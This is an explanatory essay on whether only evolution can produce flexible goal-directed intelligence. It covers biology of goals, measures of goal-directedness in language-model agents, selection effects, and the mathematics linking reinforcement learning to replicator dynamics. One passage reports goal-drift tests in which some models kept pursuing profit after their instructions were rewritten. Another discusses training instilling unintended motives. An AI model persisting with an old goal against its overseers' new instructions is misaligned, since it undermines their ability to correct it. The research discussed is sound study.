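# Is evolution the only route to flexible goal-directed intelligence, and do engineered systems need evolved motivations?

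## What does it mean for a system to have a goal, or to care about something?

Animals look for food, avoid predators and raise young, and many can find a new way when the usual one fails. Natural selection produced these animals, and they act from hunger, fear, attachment and other motives. Engineers now build machines that also pursue outcomes. Some play chess, some walk over rough ground, and some are language-model agents, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about how closely these machines resemble animals. Some hold that only evolution can produce intelligence that pursues goals flexibly, or that a machine without evolved motives has no goals of its own. Others reply that machines already do difficult work without caring about anything, and that they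 would develop a drive to survive only if people left them to copy themselves and compete.

Part of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. The word can refer to the temperature set on a thermostat, the cheese at the end of a maze, or the child a parent would die for, and an argument that is sound for one of these can fail for another.

### Persistence and change of means

Biologists also had trouble with the word "goal", because explaining things by their ends, or teleology, suggested that evolution follows a plan, which Darwin's theory rules out. Yet some behaviour is directed at an end, as when salmon return to the streams where they hatched. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term "teleonomy" for the purposiveness that organisms really have, as Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Ernst Mayr adopted the term and held that a teleonomic process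 has an endpoint at which it stops and an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, that guides it there. Since the program exists before the behaviour starts, no future event has to cause it. Okasha doubts that there is such a program, because genes react to their surroundings throughout development and do not hold a fixed set of instructions. Mayr's definition is also a poor starting point for a dispute about machines, because insisting that the program be evolved rules out goals in engineered systems by definition. Mayr himself seems to have wanted to include the workings of a clock.

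The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead at how a system behaves and how its parts correct for disturbance. He identified two properties, persistence and plasticity. Lee and McShea (2020) developed ways to measure both in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Their example of persistence is a homing torpedo that veers towards a noisy pod of whales and, once the whales have passed, turns back towards the ship. They score persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves towards its goal, so an object that wanders at random scores zero. Plasticity, in their sense, is the ability to find the goal from different starting distances, and they score it by comparing the system's path with a straight line to the goal. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a source of heat. Both properties varied by degree and were partly independent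 of each other.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that keeps tending towards one outcome and changes its means when circumstances change. This is a stronger notion than reaching the same outcome from a different starting point, and the dispute about evolution requires it. Goal-directed behaviour is *flexible* if the system can reach the outcome by new means in situations for which nothing specifically prepared it.

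A thermostat persists in keeping a room warm, turning the heating on if someone opens a window. But it has only one way to warm the room, and if the boiler is broken it will keep signalling for heat indefinitely. A bacterium that currents push off course resumes its way towards the sugar, but it can only swim straight or tumble and set off in another direction. A chess program is far more flexible, though only within chess. Every reply by the opponent is a disturbance, and the program can respond by dropping an attack and heading for an endgame, even in a position that no one has ever played.

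In a sharper test, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a reward, then makes the reward unattractive by conditioning. According to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha sets out, a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while a rat that stops was pressing for the reward. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn the new connection if the experimenter makes the reward depend on a different action. He argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha finds the second too strict, since an animal might act on something like a desire without understanding what causes what. Such experiments matter because appearances mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. They follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, though they look as if they had planned the route.

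Language-model agents pass more of these tests than their training on text might suggest. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an agent built on a fairly small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in mazes drawn as text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating the maze, mirroring it or swapping start and finish made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent persisted and changed its means, fetching the key first and reaching the goal in every run. But it was also drawn towards things that look like goals. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.

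Failure is harder to read, because a system may fall short through inability or through lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by testing models on each part of a task alone and working out how well they would do on the whole task if they used everything they had shown. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result),

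so that 1 means full use of ability and 0 means no better than chance. Most of the models of early 2025, which newer ones have long since overtaken, scored below 1. Told to build the tallest tower from blocks that they could measure only roughly, they took fewer measurements of each block than when the height of a block was the whole question. The researchers also made a tower collapse partway through and watched whether the model would start again, much as psychologists watch how long people stick at an anagram that may have no solution.

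Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such tests find nothing objective. A mouse heading for some cheese might have this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger as its goal, and it would take the same path through the maze in each case. If a black hole replaced the cheese, the mouse would end up there whichever way it ran, so every movement would be a perfect pursuit of the black hole. On their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Okasha has similar worries about definitions based on behaviour alone, which struggle to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl and to account for a salmon heading for a stream that has dried up. He tentatively suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues decoded a coarse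 map from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the agent and its goal. But information that researchers can decode may not drive the behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is just as hard to tell from internal probes exactly which goal a system has.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to identify a system's one true goal. It is weaker against rough comparisons, which are about as precise as the dispute over evolution requires. An experimenter can test whether a mouse is seeking a particular piece of cheese by swapping it for another. A rat that stops pressing a lever when the reward is spoiled differs from a marble on any account of goals.

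### Task targets, drives and cares

A chess program works towards checkmate, but few people would say that checkmate matters to it. Checkmate is its *task target*, an outcome that a system is set to reach within one task, whether or not that outcome matters to it. A *care* is a lasting motive that holds across situations and matters to the system itself, which defends it or trades it off against other motives. A *drive*, such as hunger, is an internal state that pushes behaviour towards restoring some condition, and it usually subsides once the condition returns. A bird's hunger fades after a meal, but its attachment to its chicks does not fade when they are safe. The body also does some goal-directed work without drives. It keeps the water content of the blood near 90 per cent without the animal wanting anything, and the animal looks for water only when it becomes thirsty.

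Philosophers disagree about whether something can matter to a system itself only if the system is alive, only if it has an evolutionary history, or without either. Observers can at least look for signs that a system cares about something. It acts on that concern in many situations, including those where nobody has set a task. It expends effort, takes risks or gives up other things it seeks. It also resists when someone tries to overwrite the motive or when pressure tends to wear the motive away. The piping plover, a small shorebird, shows some of these signs. When a predator comes near its young, the plover feigns a broken wing and leads the intruder off, adjusting the performance to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau concluded that the bird wants to draw the intruder away.

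No single sign proves that a system cares about something. A chess program may give up its queen to win, but it loses nothing outside the game. A system might resist a change to its goal only because the change would stop it from finishing its current task. The evidence that a system cares gets stronger as the signs accumulate over time and across different settings.

None of them implies consciousness either, alone or together. Okasha points out that an inner representation of a goal need not be conscious, since cognitive science routinely attributes to parts of the brain representations that the person is unaware of. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) goes further and holds that goal-directedness needs no intentionality, meaning no mental state about the goal.

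Language-model agents can hold firmly to a task target without caring about it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks and under pressure. Newer models are steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026), agents ran a simulated investment fund under instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed them to choose companies with low emissions. All but the oldest model kept pursuing profit over 30 steps with almost no deviation. In another test, the researchers let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Since new instructions were enough to end their pursuit of profit, profit was a task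 target for these models and not something they cared about, however steadily they had pursued it.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not switch goals and kept seeking profit, which looks like resistance to being overwritten. Menon and colleagues leave open whether these models missed the change or disregarded it. Another possible explanation is that the models continued whatever pattern they found in the record they were given, without caring about profit. When Qwen took over from a weaker model that had strayed from the profit goal, it strayed too, though a system that cared about profit should have returned to that goal. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting mostly adopted the new goal. All of these experiments test goals given in a prompt. Training may also leave a model with standing tendencies, such as favouring short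 answers, that such tests do not measure, as Everitt and colleagues note of their own.

### Why a trait evolved and what moves the animal

*Natural selection* is change in a population because heritable differences affect how many descendants its members leave. The standard statement of its conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three:

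1. Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

In a 1985 passage quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he called the conditions both necessary and sufficient. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the 1970 version as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject, but thinks it needs reformulating.

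The conditions for selection do not include genes, wants or even scarcity. Lewontin observes that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. He also describes a test-tube experiment in which an enzyme copied RNA. With a chemical present that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant therefore had a large advantage in *fitness*, which means expected success in leaving descendants or copies, when the chemical was present, even though it had no motives. The conditions also do not specify who, if anyone, decides which variants reproduce. The process is called *blind selection* when no one chooses and *domestication* when people control breeding.

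Animals have motives, but these differ from the reasons their traits evolved. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day in response to light, and an experimenter can steer them with a lamp. The habit probably evolved because of something that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. Biologists may say that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha considers this useful shorthand for the behaviour's evolutionary function, and thinks the bee does not really want anything. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Evolution explains this behaviour well, because it helps the fluke reproduce.

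We therefore cannot infer what an animal cares about from the history of its species. Selection favoured ancestors that survived and bred, but their descendant may have no desire for survival itself. It may only feel hunger, fear heights and like warm places, and together these usually keep it alive.

### Three claims

The view that goal-directed intelligence needs evolution combines three claims:

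1. The historical claim: all flexible goal pursuit known so far came from evolution.
2. The only-route claim: nothing but evolution can produce it.
3. The motive claim: any system that has it must have evolved motivations, or motivations much like them.

The historical claim has become harder to apply because language-model agents did not evolve, but evolved creatures built them and wrote the text they learned from. People will differ on whether that counts as coming from evolution. Even if the historical claim is entirely true, it does not follow that evolution is the only route. In 1900, someone could correctly say that no known heavier-than-air machine or creature could carry a person's weight in sustained powered flight, and that all the accomplished fliers (insects, birds and bats) had evolved, yet still expect engineers to build an aeroplane. Likewise, a roboticist today can accept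 the historical claim about goals and still expect engineers to build a system that has them.

A researcher can accept the only-route claim and still reject the motive claim. She might believe that flexible planning is too intricate for anyone to design, and so breed programs over thousands of generations, keeping those that escape from unfamiliar mazes. This is evolution by artificial rather than natural selection. Because nothing in her procedure rewards hunger, fear or a wish to go on existing, she expects to find none of them in the programs she keeps.

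The opposite combination is also possible. An engineer may design a robot by hand, without any selection, and still be convinced it will cope with the unexpected only if it has something like hunger when its battery runs low and something like fear near a staircase. He denies that evolution is the only route to flexible goal-directed intelligence, but he accepts that engineered systems need motivations like those that evolved. A single engineered machine that pursued goals flexibly would prove him right about the route, but it would prove him wrong about motivations only if it had nothing like hunger or fear.

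## Why do some hold that only natural selection produces flexible goal pursuit?

A system that can work out a thousand ways to act still needs something that makes one outcome worth more than another. People who regard natural selection as the only route usually begin here, with the origin of values. The writer S. Abbas Raza gave a short version of the case in 2015, in Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, one of many answers to that website's question about machines that think. His argument runs roughly as follows:

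1. People use their abilities according to values, such as the need to survive and reproduce, and emotions that fit their surroundings. Some people with damage to the brain's emotional centres reason perfectly well and still cannot function in society.
2. Billions of years of evolution supplied most of these values.
3. Engineers could make an AI in two ways. They could write programs for many separate tasks and join them together, or they could work out how the human brain functions and reproduce it in a machine.
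4. By the first method, the AI would have whatever values its programmers chose.
5. By the second, it would have copies of emotional centres that suit a human body. An AI would need very different things to survive, and only a long process of reproduction, variation and selection could give it desires of its own.
6. Neither method includes such a process, so neither would produce an AI with its own purposes.

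The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Birth of Intelligence* (2020). He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "for the purpose of life". In The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence* (2023), he explains that the definition needs this phrase to settle who picks the problem and which solution is good. The better solution is the one that leads to more replication. His definition covers the Venus flytrap, which counts the electrical signals that its prey sets off, and *Lacrymaria*, a single-celled hunter with no nervous system. It excludes present-day computers because, as Lee says in The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), people choose the problems that AI solves. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he calls machines surrogates of human intelligence and expects them to remain so until someone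 creates artificial life that can physically copy itself.

Raza thinks that programs might write beautiful music, and Lee notes that they already beat people at Go and poker. Both can accept that a machine may reach an outcome by new means, but they deny that the outcome is the machine's own. The claim that only natural selection produces flexible goal pursuit is stronger, and it also requires the premise that a system without purposes of its own cannot pursue goals flexibly. Raza's remark about brain damage and Lee's point that animals cope with many different problems in many different environments give that premise some support. To judge it, we have to look at what values do inside an animal and how selection put them there.

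### How selection builds goal pursuit

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It swims by rotating several thin filaments. When its motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. Because the cell cannot steer, it can move towards food only by changing how long it runs before it tumbles.

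A bacterium swims towards food by comparing the food level around it now with the level moments ago. Receptors on its surface bind sugars and amino acids, and they control an enzyme inside the cell that activates a signalling protein. The more of this active protein reaches the motors, the more likely they are to reverse and make the cell tumble. When the cell swims into richer water, its receptors bind more food molecules, the enzyme slows down, the signal weakens and the run continues. In poorer water the signal strengthens and the cell soon tumbles. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the food even though each turn is close to random.

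This would fail if the receptors responded only to the amount of food, because in a rich patch they would keep suppressing tumbles and the cell would swim straight out the other side. Adaptation prevents this. Over several seconds, other enzymes attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which bring the tumbling rate back to normal even though the food is still there. Because the tags change more slowly than the receptors bind food, they reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago. This memory lets the cell respond to whether conditions are getting better or worse.

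This mechanism could have arisen without foresight. If an ancestral cell ran and tumbled at random, a variant that tumbled slightly later when food was increasing would have eaten a little more and divided a little sooner, and its descendants would have inherited the delay. The real history was surely more complicated, but variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are enough to preserve each improvement of this kind. This process is slow because a bacterium's genes fix how it responds, so a new kind of response requires new mutations, whereas an animal that learns can change its behaviour within its lifetime.

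In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny describes how selection could lead from fixed responses to flexible ones. The philosopher David Spurrett sets out this account in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), then disputes part of it. The account starts with an animal that has one response to one cue, like a cockroach that runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. Such a mechanism needs few resources and works as long as the cue is reliable. But other animals can exploit it. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, then eat the fireflies that approach. Where single cues mislead, selection can favour animals that combine several. For example, a reed warbler judges whether an egg in its nest is a cuckoo's by the egg's size, shape and colour, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. Selection can also favour animals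 that have several responses to one situation, so that an animal that notices a predator may flee, approach it, or carry on with more vigilance.

An animal with several possible responses has to choose between them. Sterelny thinks that drives such as thirst can manage much of this, with a built-in ranking to decide which prevails when two conflict. Sea slugs have an even simpler arrangement. They eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, but a hormone released during laying suppresses feeding, so the slug does not have to compare the value of its eggs with the value of a meal. Preferences, in Sterelny's view, differ from drives because they represent a state of the outside world that the animal aims at. He thinks they evolved late, perhaps only in the human lineage, and that they allow an animal to act without an immediate pleasant feeling, to learn new wants and to settle conflicts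 without simply letting one drive win.

Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that the line is so sharp. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, so even simple animals can acquire new wants. Human preferences may still depend on feeling. Papineau cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who could no longer react emotionally to real or imagined events and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. This is the sort of case Raza has in mind. It is good evidence that human decisions depend on emotion, but it comes from damage to a brain in which emotion and decision evolved together. A system with a different design might not fail in the same way.

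Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, puts preferences much earlier in evolution than Sterelny does. He uses the word more modestly, for internal states, not necessarily conscious, that rank the available actions according to the animal's condition and surroundings. Suppose a thirsty antelope sees a waterhole that may have a lion nearby. If the antelope always put safety first, it might die of thirst, but if it always put water first, it would walk up to the lion. A fixed ranking would not let it accept a small risk for a large drink and refuse a large risk for a small one. To make that trade, it has to weigh water against danger on a single scale, which Spurrett compares to a common currency. As the antelope gets thirstier, drinking rises on the scale until it outweighs the risk. Calories could not serve as the currency, because sometimes water or time is scarce rather than food.

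Animals do behave somewhat like this. Very hungry animals often take foraging risks that well-fed ones avoid. Rats trade off a sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain. In experiments Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and received juice. Before their eyes moved, activity in the brain cells corresponding to each target varied with the reward the monkey could expect from it. Spurrett also counts learning from reward as a sign of preferences, and biologists have found such learning in bees, crabs and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. He does not claim that any animal has a complete and consistent ranking. Comparing values takes time and energy, so brains use shortcuts, and some urgent responses bypass comparison.

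This work supports the idea that flexible behaviour benefits greatly from something that ranks outcomes, but it gives much less support to the idea that only natural selection can supply the ranking. Spurrett explains preferences as a solution to the problem of dividing one body's time and effort among many needs. An engineer whose robot has one body and many tasks faces the same problem. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. Part of his evidence is a machine-learning method in which a program changes its ranking of actions whenever a reward differs from the predicted one. The program needs this ranking but no model of how its world works. If a program can have preferences in this modest sense, natural selection is not the only process that can produce them.

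### Why animals want sugar

Raza lists the need to survive and reproduce among the values that people share with the earliest forms of life. But something else usually drives an animal's behavior, as with the plankton that follow light. A squirrel hides nuts in autumn because it has an urge to, and it probably has no idea that winter is coming. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why selection tends to produce such urges: the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winter before any of them had a brain that could understand what winter was.

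The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes could connect sweetness to an existing reward system. To make an animal want nutrition itself, they would have had to give it the concept of nutrition, the knowledge of which foods are nutritious, and a link from that knowledge to its appetite. The simpler change was enough because sweet foods were usually good sources of energy where people evolved. Selection acts on what animals do, so it could not favour an ancestor who ate fruit for the sake of her descendants over one who ate the same fruit because it was sweet.

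The difference shows when conditions change, because an animal can keep wanting something that no longer goes along with fitness. People now make sweets that harm those who eat too many, and sweeteners that stimulate the sugar receptors but provide almost no energy. According to the same essay, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that an experimenter has silenced.

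Lee recognises this gap. Borrowing from economics, he treats the genes as a principal and the brain as an agent that acts on their behalf, sometimes badly, as in addiction. He adds that evolution eliminates brains whose behaviour prevents their genes from replicating. That may be true over many generations, but individuals still have a great deal of freedom. A couple who decide to have no children, use contraception reliably for thirty years and arrange their careers around the decision have solved a complicated problem. According to Lee, true intelligence should promote the replication of the genes that created it. By that standard, the couple's success counts against their intelligence, which is hard to believe. Replication explains how people came to have such abilities, but it is a poor measure of how intelligently they use them.

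The gap between fitness and motive is also a problem for Raza's fourth step, in which programmers simply choose what an AI will want. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that machine training, like selection, strengthens whatever happens to produce good results, so it may give a system urges its makers did not intend. If so, a machine could acquire aims that nobody chose, even without natural selection.

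### The only known source

Even if natural selection produced every flexible goal-seeker before computers, that would not show that it is the only route, just as the record of flight in 1900 did not rule out aeroplanes. The lack of other sources is evidence against them only if they had a chance to work, and for nearly all of the roughly four billion years of life on Earth, there was nobody to try another method.

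The evidence is also limited because every known animal descends from the same early life, so a crow and a monkey are not independent in the way that life on two planets would be. Still, flexible intelligence evolved more than once. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases show that selection can produce flexible intelligence repeatedly once nervous systems exist, but because selection produced all of them,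 they do not show that other methods would fail.

David Chalmers and Hans Moravec draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, capable engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom say this reasoning overlooks an observation selection effect. Whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because planets where it failed have no one to observe the failure. Our existence therefore does not show, by itself, that intelligence was easy to evolve.

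A related point, which Shulman and Bostrom do not make, counts against the only-route claim. The first intelligent beings anywhere must have come from a process that had no intelligent designer. Natural selection will be the only source of intelligence they know, whether designing a mind is impossible or nobody has done it yet, so this observation is not evidence for either possibility. Only the results of attempts to design minds can help decide between them.

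How much the selection effect weakens the optimists' argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you see your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves heads and tails equally probable.

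The Self-Indication Assumption raises the odds that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of something like 10^1000, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone does not settle whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence must come from the details of Earth's history.

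Observers could have existed without octopuses and crows, so the intelligence of these animals is fair evidence that evolving complex learning and tool use from simple nervous systems is not extremely hard. But nervous systems evolved only once, and the ancestor these animals share with us may have had some lucky feature on which all later intelligence depended. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last stretch from crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the ancestral brain happened to be unusually easy to extend.

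The timing of evolution on Earth also offers evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence required. If intelligence requires several very improbable steps in a fixed order, and a planet has limited time to complete them, then on the few planets that succeed, the steps will tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have remained habitable for roughly another billion. A gap of that size fits a handful of hard steps, probably fewer than eight. It also suggests that at most one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the optimists' argument but does not defeat it. They also insist that the inference from evolution to engineering needs separate support, and point out that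 evolution shows one way to produce intelligence, which may not be the only way or the easiest.

If natural selection were the only way to produce flexible goal pursuit, building AI would take an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and today's largest machines still fall far short of the lower figure. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, without evolving immune systems or the chemistry of cells. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

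### Engineers evolved too

Those who hold that evolution is the only route to flexible goal pursuit can argue that engineered machines are no exception, because evolution produced the brains that design them. The Next Web gives a similar account based on Lee's work. In it, genetic evolution is an outer loop, learning within a lifetime is a loop inside it, and AI is a third loop that runs faster than the other two but stays within their limits.

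The fact that a builder evolved tells us little about which methods the builder can use. Every machine on Earth so far has its origins in natural selection, because evolved beings built it. The same is true of bridges, and nobody concludes that engineers must use selection to design them.

The answer does not help Raza or Lee either. If having an evolved maker were enough, a chess computer would meet the condition for having purposes of its own, and both deny that it has any. Raza requires the system itself to go through reproduction, variation and selection, which self-copying programs might do but a chess computer does not. Lee requires the machine to copy itself. If the only-route claim is read loosely, so that a designed mind counts as evolved because its designers evolved, it is safe from counterexamples but rules out nothing an engineer might build. The strict reading rules out a great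 deal, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Machines can depend on evolution more substantially if they borrow from evolved minds. Lee credits neuroscience with helping to produce current AI, and language models learn from writing full of human plans and reasons for acting. Such a model may owe evolution much of its way of solving problems, as well as its existence. But a program that learns chess from the rules and from games against itself takes far less from human minds than one trained on human writing. Researchers can therefore compare such programs to find out how much flexibility they lose when they have less human material to learn from.

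## Have engineers produced flexible goal pursuit by another route?

Engineers usually make programs that play chess or write software by starting with one program and changing it in small steps until it does better, rather than by breeding programs. This training resembles evolution, since both strengthen whatever works. If training were a form of evolution, trained programs would not be evidence of another route, so the two need to be compared in some detail.

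### How training works

Most of these programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network had a single weight *w* and its error were (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1 the slope of the error is −4, so subtracting a tenth of the slope moves *w* to 1.4, closer to 3, where the error is zero.

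Natural selection involves no such calculation. Mutations might put some individuals at 1.4 and others at 0.6, and the first group would have to leave more descendants before the population's average rose. This is easy with one weight, but a large network has billions, and gradient descent calculates which way to change all of them at once.

Language models first learn from text in this way. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the error is large when it gave the actual one a low probability. The computer keeps the altered weights of this single network, which doesn't compete with other networks or reproduce.

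Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it begins with variation. The program tries different actions, partly at random, and a rule called the *reward function* gives each attempt a numerical score. The computer then adjusts the weights so that actions that scored higher than expected become more likely. The program's tendencies to act in certain ways don't reproduce, however. They get stronger or weaker within one program, much as a rat comes to press a lever more often when pressing produces food.

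In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. The copies serve as opponents and need not compete to leave descendants. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, still had a step like selection, in which a newly trained version replaced the current one only if it won at least 55 per cent of the games in a trial match. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the trial and continually updated a single network, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero.

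### The mathematics of the likeness

In one simple case, reinforcement learning and selection follow the same equation. Biologists and game theorists describe a population of competing types with the replicator equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare with common learning methods. If type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and has payoff *f*ᵢ, and the average payoff is *f̄*, then

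d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

A type that does better than average gains share, and one that does worse loses it. Take three types with equal shares and payoffs of 1, 2 and 4. The average payoff is 7/3, so their shares change at these rates:

- payoff 1: (1/3)(1 − 7/3) = −4/9
- payoff 2: (1/3)(2 − 7/3) = −1/9
- payoff 4: (1/3)(4 − 7/3) = +5/9

The three types could be strains of bacteria in a flask, or three actions open to a single program that chooses action *i* with probability *x*ᵢ. Such a program commonly stores a score *y*ᵢ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, *x*ᵢ = e^*y*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*y*ⱼ. The probability *x*ᵢ then changes at a rate equal to *x*ᵢ times the difference between the growth rate of *y*ᵢ and the probability-weighted average growth rate of all the scores.

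The natural policy gradient is a form of reinforcement learning that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the program's choices rather than its scores. With fixed payoffs, it changes each score at the rate *f*ᵢ − *f̄*. The weighted average of these rates is zero, so each probability *x*ᵢ changes at the rate *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*), which is the replicator equation.

The ordinary gradient raises each score at the rate *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) instead. The extra *x*ᵢ carries through to the probabilities:

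d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ[*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) − Σⱼ *x*ⱼ²(*f*ⱼ − *f̄*)].

With equal shares, this gives exactly a third of the replicator rates (−4/27, −1/27 and +5/27), so the two methods differ only in speed. The real difference appears when the shares are unequal. Suppose the best action is rare:

| Payoff | Share now | Replicator rate | Ordinary-gradient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.123 |
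| 2 | 0.4 | +0.12 | +0.090 |
| 4 | 0.1 | +0.23 | +0.033 |

The best action gains share fastest under the replicator equation, but under the ordinary gradient the middling action gains almost three times as fast as the best one because the program already chooses it more often.

This can matter a lot when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues had a program play matching pennies, which it won by making the same choice as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. By the time of the switch, the program trained with the ordinary gradient hardly ever chose tails, so it was slow to change. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the program's shortfall from the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for a learning rule called Hedge, whose continuous version is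 the replicator equation.

Some methods in practical use are closer to the replicator form, including proximal policy optimisation, a popular kind of reinforcement learning. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the replicator equation from a version of this method in which the steps become infinitely small.

But the equation describes only how shares change. It does not include mutation, so a type that starts with no share never gets any, and it does not specify where payoffs come from. For the bacteria, payoff is the rate at which a strain leaves copies, and a strain that always destroyed itself before dividing would disappear. For the program, payoff is whatever the reward function awards. Suppose the third action, with its payoff of 4, is to finish the job and switch the program off. Its share still grows at a rate of 5/9, because the training procedure makes that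 action more likely and then starts the program again. An option can gain share without preserving itself or doing anything to spread, so we cannot argue that trained systems will want to survive merely because training follows the same equation as selection.

### What training retains

The likeness between training and natural selection may still help to predict a trained system's motives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a behavioral selection model, which predicts motives from what training retains. But reward, like selection, acts only on behaviour. If a tendency to help the user and a tendency to do whatever scores well both earn the maximum reward on every training task, the reward does not favour either.

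The outcome may then depend on where training began. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a program that mixes several fixed policies, or ways of responding to each situation. They prove that under the ordinary gradient, the share of every policy that earns less than the best shrinks towards zero. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead, whereas under the replicator equation the ratio between them would stay the same.

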